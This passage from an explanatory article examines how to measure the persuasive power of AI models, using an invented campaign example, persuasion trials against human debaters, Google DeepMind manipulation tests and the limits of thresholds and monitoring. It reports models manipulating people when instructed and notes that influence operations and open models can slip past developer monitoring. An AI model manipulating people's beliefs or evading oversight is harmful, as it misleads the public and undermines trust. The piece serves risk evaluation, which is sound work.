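| The campaign contacts 50 million people | 15,000 |

The 14% is the share of the AI's effect that remained after five to ten months in the study with the debaters. Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, but some can vary much more than others. Reach can vary by a factor of thousands, while in that study the AI was less than three times as persuasive as ordinary online workers and about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters.

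Attention may be the hardest of the four to get. Participants in the trials earned about £12 an hour to talk to a stranger about politics, and few people who receive an unwanted message will spend 14 minutes on it. A less persuasive method can therefore have a larger total effect if more people pay attention to it. In the 2025 study, a 200-word written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. If the invented campaign sent a message with a 2-point effect and 10% of people read it, it would produce 1,000 lasting changes instead of 300.

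But persuasive skill and reach are partly linked, because a model also replaces labour. Human persuaders would need about 4,700 hours to hold those 20,000 conversations.

How much the 300 matter also depends on when and where they occur. Just before a vote, a change doesn't need to last, so the relevant number is 600. Those 600 people could change the result in a district decided by 200 votes, but probably not if they were scattered across a country. Of the four numbers in the example, a test before release can measure only the shift, and perhaps how much of it lasts.

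### Why no single result fixes a threshold

Google DeepMind's team treats small, low-stakes losses as an indicator of larger ones because causing participants real harm would be indefensible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also names ethics as an obstacle to realistic tests. As a result, researchers know least about the people who may be most at risk, such as those in a mental health crisis. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test ethically in higher-stakes settings, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

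Even for milder harms, whether a model crosses a threshold depends on choices that the testers make. If a developer set its threshold at twice the odds of switching sides, Gemini 3 Pro would be over it on investment and under it on health. On policy, it would be over the threshold only when told to manipulate, and by so little that the result could be chance. If the threshold were instead 5 points on an opinion scale, the result would depend on when opinions were measured. The AI that beat the debaters was far over that threshold on the day and well under it some months later.

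How persuasive an AI appears depends just as much on the baseline. The same AI was 8 points better than ordinary people, 4 points better than coached debaters and, when limited to human speed, no better than the debaters. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o had an effect about 3 points larger than a written message and about 9 points larger than no persuasion.

The trials also measured the effect of a single conversation on an issue, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week and tens of millions use AI companions. If each conversation shifts someone's view by 3 points and half of any shift fades within a month, the total shift levels off at 6 points with one conversation a month and about 19 with one a week. This assumes later conversations work as well as the first. They probably wouldn't, since the listener has already heard the arguments, though trust might grow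 with use. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. Until someone answers it, a small effect from one conversation doesn't rule out a large effect over a year.

### Ways to narrow the gap

One way to address the ethical problem is to test harmless behaviours that resemble the harmful ones. Studies already do this with petitions, donations and staked bonuses, which are better evidence than opinions if opinions don't predict action. But these behaviours require participants to give up very little. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, the AI raised petition signing by 5 to 7 points but donations by only 2 to 3. If the effect keeps shrinking as the stakes rise, a large effect on petitions may be weak evidence that AI could persuade someone to give up their life savings. Researchers could test this by offering several decisions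 with steadily higher stakes, up to the limit that an ethics board would accept, and measuring how quickly the effect falls.

The advantage of comparing models with expert humans is that it gives a fixed point that outsiders can understand and other laboratories can repeat. But the models in the study, which include several from 2025, would already have passed a threshold of "more persuasive than experts in typed conversation". If passing it did not lead to severe harm, the threshold would be too low to justify the strongest safeguards by itself. It might still be a sensible point to start measuring other things, such as how people use the model.

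Monitoring, which OpenAI prefers, can provide some of the numbers that a trial doesn't, such as how many people reply to an operation's messages and how often they come back. This evidence is becoming more relevant because political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. A company could combine the reach it observes with the effect measured in a trial to estimate roughly how many people changed their minds, as in the invented example.

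It would still not see the changes themselves, and it would have no record of a group that trained an open model to persuade people on its own, using one small enough to run on a laptop, like some of the models in the 2025 study.
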